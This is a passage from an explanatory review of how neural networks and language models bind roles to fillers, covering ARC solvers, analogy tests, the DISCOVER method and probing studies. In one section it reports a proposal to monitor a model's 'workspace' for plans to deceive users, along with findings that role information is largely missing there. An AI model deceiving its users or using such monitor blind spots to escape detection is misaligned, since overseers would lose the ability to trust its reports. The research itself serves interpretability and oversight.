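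Joffe and Eliasmith trace most failures to the fixed lists they gave the solver, which can't invent a new kind of object or action. It also can't apply two actions to an object in sequence, handle an object of several colours, or merge several objects into one. A few errors come from the vectors themselves. Similar shapes have similar vectors, which helps the solver generalise but can also make it generalise too far. If the examples contain no U-shaped object, it may move a U when the rule covers only O-shaped objects. It solved 89.0 percent of the Sort-of-ARC tasks with a shape condition. Different colours have unrelated vectors, and it solved every task with a colour condition.

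Each of the four vector symbolic systems learned something, but none of them learned what the parts of a puzzle are.

| System | What the designers supplied | What the system learned |
|---|---|---|
| NVSA | the attributes and their vectors, all the rules, the right rule for each attribute in the training puzzles | how to turn the image of a panel into a vector |
| Learn-VRF | the true attributes, vectors that add when bound, a template with six slots, the number of rules | which panels go in which slots |
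| ARLC | the same, with twelve slots and a division into the current row and the others | which panels go in which slots, once for all rows |
| Joffe and Eliasmith's ARC solver | three properties of objects, six definitions of an object, eleven actions | for each task, which definition and actions to use, when to use them, and with what values |

### General-purpose models on ARC

General-purpose language models now do far better on ARC. Vahdati and colleagues surveyed the field as of February 2026. By then, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored over 96 percent on ARC-AGI-1 at about $7 a task and 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2 at about $14 a task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 93.0 percent on ARC-AGI-1 for less than $2 a task.

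Entries to the annual ARC competition have to run on much less computing power. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* gives the budget as $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each. The best entry of 2025 solved 24 percent of the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in the results of December 4, 2026, the winner solved 91.25 percent and three more teams passed 85 percent.

The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the static grids with small games and doesn't tell the player the rules or the goal. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on September 3, 2026 by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the organisation's own harness, the software that connects a model to the game and determines what it can carry over from one move to the next. With a harness that kept the model's earlier reasoning, it scored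 99.9 percent. It needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96 percent of the levels. Faisal reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since reached 100 percent with the second kind of harness.

One model's score differed by 37 points depending on the set-up. OpenAI had also found in July that the set-up matters. According to its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6, tripled when the harness kept the model's reasoning and condensed long histories. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that ARC Prize revised five of its metrics after the launch of GPT-6 Astra. None of this changes the comparison with the vector symbolic solver, which solved 3 percent of the evaluation tasks in the easiest version and none in the second.

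### Letter strings and stories

Researchers have also given language models tests that psychologists designed specifically to study analogy. In a letter-string analogy, abc changes to abd, and the solver has to say what ijk changes to. Most people answer ijl. Based partly on results from such problems, Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported in 2023 that large language models had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy. Holyoak had helped design both ACME and LISA.

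Lewis and Mitchell disputed this in 2024. Models might succeed without grasping the relation if they had seen many similar problems during training, so Lewis and Mitchell repeated the experiment and added versions with a shuffled alphabet or non-letter symbols. If the alphabet begins x, l, k, w, for instance, then xlk should change to xlw. According to *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026), which summarises the dispute, people did significantly better than every model, and even small changes to the alphabet made the models significantly worse. The models' errors included applying plausible but unintended rules, such as always replacing the last letter with the same letter.

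The objection was a good one in 2024, but the best models have since overcome it on this test. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) tested five recent models on 1,200 problems each in a scrambled alphabet, with six kinds of transformation and two sizes of step between letters. At high reasoning effort, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 99.17 percent right for one step size and 97.33 percent for the other, but its results varied with the level of effort. Several models had trouble with problems that require correcting a faulty sequence.

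There is less evidence on stories, which are closer to Plate's episodes, and it is older. *Structural Ranking* describes a 2024 test of analogies between stories in natural language. Larger models did better, but their advantage shrank as the stories got longer. We would learn more about retrieval and mapping from a similar test of current models than from letter strings, which, unlike stories, have hardly any surface details that can mislead.

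### What higher scores do and do not settle

None of these language models has a hand-designed binding operation, so their scores refute the claim that a system needs a built-in vector symbolic algebra to solve Raven-like puzzles or letter-string analogies. The scores also count against the older view that neural networks cannot apply a rule to unfamiliar material. The models may have learned something equivalent to binding, but only inspecting their internal activity could establish whether they have.

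GPT-6 Astra's behaviour illustrates the difficulty. ARC Prize reports that it turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state of play. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls this "extraordinarily" vindicating for those who, like him, have argued for symbolic models of the world. But the rules and shorthand are written notes, and they don't show whether the system reasons with symbols internally, just as a person's pencil-and-paper notes don't show how their brain solved a puzzle. Marcus also regrets how little outsiders know about how the system works.

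A system can also score well without the ability a test is meant to measure, as happened with RAVEN's answer options, and language models may have seen similar puzzles in training. Vahdati and colleagues say that nobody can tell how much of the progress within each version of ARC comes from better reasoning and how much from such contamination or from tuning to the benchmark. With vector symbolic systems such as ARLC, we know exactly how the system gets its answers, but success with a template made for Raven's rules is little evidence that it could find rules of another kind.

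The vector symbolic systems look much more data-efficient than the language models. Learn-VRF needs one pass through a set of puzzles, and Joffe and Eliasmith's solver needs only the examples in the task itself. But their designers supplied knowledge that a language model has to learn from data. Small neural networks that don't depend on massive pretraining are a fairer comparison for the ARC solver. Vahdati and colleagues report that CompressARC, with 76,000 weights, scored between 20 and 34 percent on ARC-AGI-1, and that the Tiny Recursive Model, with 7 million, scored 45 percent. Both did much better than the vector symbolic solver, without its list of eleven actions. Large amounts of data can also replace a designer's knowledge. The winners of the 2025 competition used hundreds of thousands of artificial examples to reach 24 percent on ARC-AGI-2.

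Costs are hard to compare for a similar reason. A price of $2 or $14 a task covers running a model but not training it, which is far more expensive. The low running cost of a vector symbolic solver likewise excludes the time its designers spent deciding what counts as an object and what can happen to one.

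## Role-filler structure found inside trained networks

A language model's vectors look like meaningless lists of numbers, so inspecting them is not enough to show whether the model has learned to bind roles to fillers. Researchers need a test that would fail if the vectors were not made of roles and fillers.

McCoy and colleagues published such a test in August 2026. Their method, DISCOVER, fits a tensor product representation to a network's vectors, replaces the real vectors with the fitted ones, and checks whether the network behaves as before. Smolensky, who introduced tensor product representations, is a coauthor. He, McCoy and two others had introduced the method in 2019 for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. The 2026 paper extends it to large language models with public weights. The method needs access to a model's internal vectors, so outsiders can't run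 it on GPT-6 Astra.

### Replacing a network's vectors with tensor products

The simplest case is a small recurrent network that reverses lists of letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. Its encoder compresses the list into a vector of 64 numbers, and its decoder writes out the reversed list from that vector alone. McCoy and colleagues trained ten copies on lists of up to six letters, and all ten reversed every test list correctly. The vector must therefore encode which letters were in the list and where. DISCOVER tests a hypothesis about how it does this.

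1. **Propose roles and fillers.** The fillers are the letters. The roles might be first, second and third.
2. **Fit a tensor product.** For Q M Z, this is (Q ⊗ first) + (M ⊗ second) + (Z ⊗ third). A matrix W and a constant vector b turn the resulting grid into 64 numbers. Training adjusts the letter vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the result is as close as possible to the encoder's own vector.
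3. **Swap it in.** The decoder receives the fitted vector instead of the encoder's. If it still writes Z M Q, the fitted vector contains what the decoder needs.

The matrix W is there because a network could hold the same structure in a rotated or stretched form, and it would be wrong to count that as a failure. Even with W, the equation is restrictive. With left-to-right roles, for example, the vectors have to satisfy

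[Q M Z] − [Q S] + [V S] = [V M Z],

since Q and S cancel and V takes the first position. A network is free to assign vectors to lists in ways that break this rule.

McCoy and colleagues tried five sets of roles on the list-reversing network.

| Roles | Role of M in the list Q M Z C | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Left to right | second | poor |
| Right to left | third from the end | nearly as good as bidirectional |
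| Bidirectional | second from the start and third from the end | at least 99.98 percent of lists right in every copy |
| Neighbours | between Q and Z | worse than bidirectional |
| Bag of words | present, like every other letter | very poor |

Right-to-left roles suit the task because the decoder always starts with the last letter, however long the list is. The bag-of-words scheme gives every letter the same role, so it simply sums the letter vectors, and its failure confirms that the network records order. The neighbour scheme has 729 possible roles and the bidirectional scheme only 21, so extra parameters don't explain the better fit.

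The experimenter still chooses the roles, as Plate did for the Spot episode. But Plate built his vectors from his roles, whereas this network was never given any, so the experimenter's choice is a guess about the network and may be wrong. In 2020, Soulos and colleagues built a version of DISCOVER that finds roles by itself. McCoy and colleagues still chose roles by hand because they wanted to study how a network combines information when they already knew what the information was.

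### How much of the structure the networks learned

The researchers repeated the experiment with four kinds of network, each trained to copy a list, reverse it, or interleave letters from its two ends. Bidirectional roles fit well in all twelve settings, averaging 97.3 percent in one and above 99 percent in the other eleven. When the researchers trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order doesn't matter, even the bag of words fit reasonably well. The networks apparently encode order mainly when it helps with the task.

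Some of the twelve results are weaker evidence of learned binding than others. The multilayer network's input is already a tensor product before any training, of the kind Smolensky identified in NETtalk, because the network has a separate bank of ten input units for each position in the list and uses the same ten-number code for a letter in every bank. The standard Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, has one vector per letter, so it could add a code for the letter to a code for its position. DISCOVER would fit that sum too, because if one element of every filler vector and every role vector is always 1, the grid contains a copy of the filler and a copy of the role, and W can add them together.

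The better tests are the recurrent network and a modified Transformer whose decoder can use only one of the encoder's vectors. Both have to pack several letters into a single vector, and if that vector were just the sum of letter vectors and position vectors, it would not preserve which letter was in which position.

### Seven language models

A Transformer language model produces a vector for every word at every layer, so it has no single vector for a sentence. McCoy and colleagues first studied the vector for the full stop, which can contain information from everything before it. They took this vector from five layers in each of seven language models, including versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen, and trained a separate network to reconstruct the preceding text from it.

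For sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the reconstruction was perfect, and remained so with a tensor product whose roles were subject, verb and object. For sentences with more varied grammar, roles based on word position fit much better than grammatical roles.

On these harder sentences, reconstruction often improved when the tensor product replaced the real vector. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, accuracy rose from 71 to 96 percent. McCoy and colleagues infer that the vectors have a role-filler structure blurred by noise, and that the fitted equation restores it, much as a clean-up memory would. They take this to support Smolensky's view that networks approximate symbol systems without exactly implementing them. However, they built each tensor product from the actual words and positions, some of which the full stop's vector may have lost, so part of the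 improvement may come from putting that information back.

This experiment has a more basic gap, because the network that read the vectors was a new one. The information was there, but the language model itself might not use it. For GPT-OSS, the researchers therefore replaced the vectors of the whole question, at every layer, and let the model answer from the replacements. The six tasks were

- arithmetic, such as 7 + −6 × 3
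- choosing which conclusion follows from two premises
- predicting the output of a short Python program
- turning an active sentence into the passive
- changing a sentence from past to present tense
- turning a statement into a question.

GPT-OSS by itself was 76 percent accurate on the logic problems, 94 percent on the passives, and more than 96 percent on each of the other tasks. With the best set of roles, its accuracy on the replacements was within 2.36 percentage points of these figures on every task, and the gap was largest in arithmetic.

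The best roles each combine the positions of two words. They assume that a word's vector holds one role-filler pair for that word and one for every word before it. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector for "helped" contains "spy" in the role "subject noun, within the verb". The researchers wrote rules for each task to assign these positions, which gave 185 roles for arithmetic and up to 3,771 for Python. The equation has a simple form, but W alone contains about 14 million fitted numbers for each of the 25 layers. Roles based only on word order did nearly as well on the three grammar tasks.

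A good fit means that the tensor product contains everything the network needs, but the network may not use all of it. For example, a fit with bidirectional roles would also succeed on a network that used only left-to-right ones. The replacement also covers only the question. GPT-OSS still worked out the answer in its usual way, so the experiment tests how it represents a problem but not how it solves one.

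### Editing one pair at a time

If a vector is a sum of role-filler pairs, it should be possible to change one pair without changing the others. To turn Q M Z into Q M U, one subtracts the fitted vector for Z in third place from the network's real vector and adds the fitted vector for U in third place. Soulos and colleagues introduced this procedure and called it constituent surgery. It changes every number in the vector by a small, precise amount.

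McCoy and colleagues tried 31 kinds of edit on GPT-OSS. In one, they changed the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8, so the model should answer −34 instead of −14. The table gives some of the results.

| Edit | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Replace one number in a sum | 97.8 |
| Swap two numbers in a sum | 97.8 |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 95.0 |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0 |
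| Move a phrase such as "near the actor" from the object to the subject | 89.2 |
| Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | 95.8 |
| Average of all 31 kinds | 90.3 |

These edits are stronger evidence than a good fit, since they change the model's behaviour in a way that the proposed structure predicts. They might still work by shifting words along the sentence without regard to grammar. To check, the researchers used pairs of sentences such as these:

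- The dancer behind the *popular* tutor recognizes the librarian.
- The dancer recognizes the *popular* tutor behind the librarian.

In both sentences, moving "popular" to the librarian takes it from fifth place to eighth. But in the first sentence it moves from a phrase about the subject to the object, and in the second from the object to a phrase about the object. If the edits only shifted word positions, the edit for one sentence would work on the other. When such phrases were involved, the right edit worked at least 94 percent of the time and the wrong one at most 7 percent. With relative clauses, the wrong edit worked up to 61 percent of the time. GPT-OSS therefore seems to represent grammatical position, perhaps mixed with word order.

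The researchers also tried editing only the target word's vector and not those of later words. Replacing one word with another still worked almost as well, but moving a word to a new role worked much less often. The network seems to store a word's identity in that word's vector and spread information about its role over the rest of the sentence.

### Pairs that the fit had never seen

Even with a good fit and a successful edit, a network could be using a much cruder scheme that violates role-filler independence. It could have a separate, unrelated vector for every combination, such as one for Spot-as-biter and another for Spot-as-bitten, and add them up.

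McCoy and colleagues demonstrated the problem with two networks whose workings they knew. One network's encoder was a real tensor product, and the other's gave each letter-position pair its own random vector. DISCOVER fit both well. The results differed only when the researchers withheld some pairs from the fitting, for example by never including a list that began with A, and then tested lists that contained those pairs. DISCOVER handled the new pairs for the first network but failed completely for the second, because a pair's random vector can't be worked out from its letter and position.

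The researchers then applied this test to networks whose workings they didn't know. They set a demanding baseline: a system without systematic binding that still places the other letters correctly and knows which letters are left over. For a list with three unseen pairs, this system would guess one of the six ways to arrange the remaining letters. With n unseen pairs, its chance of guessing right is 1/n!, which is 50 percent for two pairs and under 1 percent for five.

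The method also needed a penalty that pushes unused elements of the role and filler vectors towards zero. Without it, the fit has enough capacity to encode each pair separately, in which case it learns nothing that carries over to new pairs. These are the results for GPT-OSS on items with two unseen pairs.

| Task | Without the penalty (%) | With the penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 8 | 43 |
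| Logic | 79 | 94 |
| Python | 93 | 100 |
| Passive | 100 | 100 |
| Present tense | 100 | 100 |
| Question | 100 | 100 |

Scores on five of the six tasks are far above the 50 percent baseline, and the arithmetic score is below it. With the penalty, the small letter networks scored between 88 and 100 percent on two unseen pairs. The researchers used the full-stop vectors of three language models to set the penalty, and in those models accuracy on items with five unseen pairs rose from 0 to between 86 and 90 percent.

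McCoy and colleagues used these figures to choose the strength of the penalty, so the figures may overstate performance. The final test used other unseen pairs. Arithmetic again failed to beat the baseline. So did the first layer of some language models and the Transformer that interleaves letters, although that Transformer had scored 100 percent on the earlier items. All other results were well above the baseline when several pairs were new.

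The arithmetic result is difficult to interpret because edits to arithmetic problems worked 97.8 percent of the time. The fit used for those edits already included the pairs, so their success does not prove systematic binding. Arithmetic may also be a hard case for the test, because there are only ten digits and the researchers withheld three of them from each position.

The researchers withheld pairs from the fitting, but the networks themselves had trained on all kinds of combinations. The test therefore shows that the codes for familiar pairs follow a common pattern, but not whether a network could handle a pair it had never seen, which was Marcus's question. McCoy and colleagues point to a study by Kim and Linzen in which networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. They suggest that a network may build orderly codes only for the combinations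 it sees in training, and leave the question to future work.

Even a perfect fit would not identify the binding operation, because DISCOVER would fit a network that used HRRs, multiply-add-permute or binary spatter codes equally well. All three are special cases of a tensor product followed by a matrix W. For example, W produces an HRR if it sums the tensor product along its diagonals. McCoy and colleagues accept this limit because they claim only that networks multiply roles by fillers and add the products, which the whole family does, so their result gives less support to any particular vector symbolic architecture.

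### King, queen and the doctor

Trained networks also support a simple kind of analogy. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that subtracting the vector for "queen" from the vector for "king" gives about the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man". *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) shows why a tensor product would behave this way.

Their derivation is easy to follow with Spot and Jane. Writing [Spot bit Jane] for a network's vector for the sentence, suppose that

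[Spot bit Jane] = W(Spot ⊗ biter + Jane ⊗ bitten) + b,

leaving out the verb. Subtracting this from [Fido bit Jane] cancels Jane and b:

[Fido bit Jane] − [Spot bit Jane] = W((Fido − Spot) ⊗ biter).

The right-hand side doesn't mention Jane, so the difference is the same whoever was bitten. Replacing Jane with John therefore gives

[Fido bit John] − [Spot bit John] = [Fido bit Jane] − [Spot bit Jane],

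which has the same form as the analogy about kings and queens. To cover the original example, we would have to assume that "king" itself has parts, such as royal in a role for rank and male in a role for sex. Zhang and McCoy did not test single words.

Zhang and McCoy tested analogies between digit sequences and between sentences instead of words. In small networks that had learned to copy or reverse six-digit sequences, vector arithmetic picked out the right sequence 99.2 percent of the time. The sentences all followed one template, "the doctor will help the student", with 77 occupations and five verbs. The correct answer had to rank first among all 29,645 possible sentences, including the three in the question, which earlier tests of word analogies had left out. They then used a fitted tensor product to compute the difference between two sentences' vectors, without running the network on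 either sentence. This worked at least as well as subtracting the network's own vectors.

The same equation explains why several other tools for inspecting networks work. A linear probe, one common tool, is a simple classifier that reads a fact, such as the subject of a sentence, from a vector. Zhang and McCoy show that unbinding a role does the same thing. The probes they built from the fitted tensor products mostly matched probes trained directly.

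A tensor product of roles and fillers accounted for 90 to 94 percent of the variation in the vectors of three sentence-embedding models, but only 64 to 74 percent in three language models, one of them GPT-OSS. Zhang and McCoy suggest that the fit is looser because the full stop's vector, used for the language models, was never trained to represent a sentence. The remaining variation may be unrelated to who did what, or it may be structure that a role-filler description leaves out.

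All of this is a long way from structure mapping. Each analogy replaces one or more fillers in a fixed template, and the experimenter supplies the three items that determine the answer. Nothing has to be retrieved, and the template already fixes which positions correspond. Take the difference between [Felix bit Mort] and [Spot bit Jane], which is

W((Felix − Spot) ⊗ biter + (Mort − Jane) ⊗ bitten).

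Unbinding the biter role from this pairs Felix with Spot only because both sentences already use the same role. The "dollar of Mexico" example also depended on shared roles. The arithmetic also has no equivalent of the systematicity principle, so it would not prefer a match between two causal chains to a match between isolated facts. Zhang and McCoy have explained why trained networks can complete proportions, but the method does not address whether these networks align two stories by their relations.

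### Where in the vector the binding is

Other researchers have asked which part of a language model's vectors carries information about roles. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues described a part of these vectors, which they called a workspace, that translates directly into words. It accounts for only 6 to 7 percent of the variation in the vectors, yet swapping a concept there changes what the model does. They proposed monitoring the workspace to find out what a model is reasoning about before it produces any output. To detect bad intentions, such a monitor would have to distinguish "the model plans to deceive the user" from "the user plans to deceive the model", which contain the same concepts in different roles.

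Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (*A Bag of Concepts?*, 2026) tested whether the workspace makes this distinction in one Qwen model and two Gemma models. They used sets of sentences such as "The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The lawyer was treated by the doctor", along with their reversals, so that word order didn't reveal the answer. They trained a linear probe to tell who had acted on whom from the vector at the end of the sentence, a task on which guessing would be 50 percent accurate.

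| Part of the vector | Accuracy across the three models (%) |
|---|---|
| Whole vector | 97.5–98.9 |
| Everything outside the workspace | 94.9–98.4 |
| A random part of the same size as the workspace | 58.9–64.3 |
| Workspace | 57.3–58.7 |

The models clearly record who did what, but almost none of that information is in the part that translates into words. More flexible probes did not find it there either.

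These probes were tested on the same pairs of people they had trained on. With a new pair, a probe on the whole vector at the end of the sentence got only 28.3 percent right, which is worse than guessing. It may look as if the models lack a general role of agent. But a tensor product would also make this hard. The difference between "the doctor treated the nurse" and its reversal is

(doctor − nurse) ⊗ (agent − patient),

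and for a driver and a passenger it is (driver − passenger) ⊗ (agent − patient). If the two pairs of people differ in unrelated ways, a linear probe that has learned the first difference has no use for the second. This would explain a score near 50 percent but not one well below it, which Dawlah and colleagues put down to their test set-up. At the word for the person, where the probe only has to read that person's role, accuracy on new pairs was 59 to 64 percent for the whole vector and about 51 percent for the workspace.

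Dawlah and colleagues also removed the most active part of the workspace to test whether the models would lose track of roles. In the larger Gemma model, accuracy on questions about who acted fell from 99 to 74 percent, while its memory for who was in the sentence remained largely intact. The other two models showed no comparable damage specific to roles. The larger Gemma was the only one trained to follow instructions, so it is unclear whether size or training explains the difference. In a third experiment, pushing the vectors along a direction for "agent" had no more effect on roles than pushing them in control directions. That result is weak evidence, however, because a check on the strength of the editing method failed in all three models.

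Feng and Steinhardt proposed a competing idea in 2024, that language models bind items with tags. These "binding identifiers" mark the items in a text that belong together. A tag need not mean anything like "biter", as long as both items have the same one. Dawlah and colleagues cite this work as evidence that the whole vector holds information about bindings, which agrees with their own probes. Tags are compatible with tensor products, since an arbitrary tag could itself serve as a role. But a tag created afresh for each text would fit poorly with DISCOVER's fixed list of roles, such as subject and object.

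### How a network might compute the bindings

DISCOVER describes the vectors but doesn't explain how a network produces them. McCoy and colleagues compare this to studying the structure of a feather without studying how feathers grow. They do not claim that any network multiplies roles by fillers, and most networks have no operation that computes an outer product. Other researchers have studied the processing. In a 2025 paper on "emergent symbolic mechanisms", Yang and colleagues identified processes inside language models that they link to abstract reasoning. McCoy and colleagues count this among several studies that found aspects of symbolic processing in trained networks.

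Dhayalkar (2026) proposes in *Attention as Binding* that attention, the central operation in a Transformer, already does something close to unbinding. Attention computes three vectors for each word, a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot products of a word's query with the keys of the words it can draw on, and a function called softmax turns these into weights that add up to 1. The word then receives the weighted sum of the values. Dhayalkar interprets keys as roles, values as fillers, and a query as a request for whatever fills a certain role. Suppose that in "Spot bit Jane" the key for Spot resembles a vector for the biter. A later word whose query matches that key will receive mostly Spot's value. Each layer adds its results to a running total, which Dhayalkar compares to superposition.

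Without softmax, the comparison is exact. The output for a query q is the sum of (q · key) × value over all the words. That equals what we get by building the tensor product

(value₁ ⊗ key₁) + (value₂ ⊗ key₂) + ...

and unbinding it with q. With softmax the match is only approximate. There is another difference, which matters for the question of capacity. A vector symbolic architecture squeezes all its pairs into one vector, where they interfere with one another, but attention keeps each word's key and value separate until the query arrives. In that respect it is closer to looking something up in a table.

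Dhayalkar lists further ways real models depart from the algebra. Their keys are not at right angles, one attention unit often does several jobs, and attention may spread over many words. Dhayalkar suggests that this interference is why models sometimes confuse variables or contradict themselves, and outlines ways to measure how closely a layer resembles a vector symbolic architecture. The paper is a conceptual synthesis, so the idea still needs tests on trained models. McCoy and colleagues cite one such test, by Knittel and colleagues in 2024, which found evidence that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, uses parts of its architecture as a role-filler account predicts.
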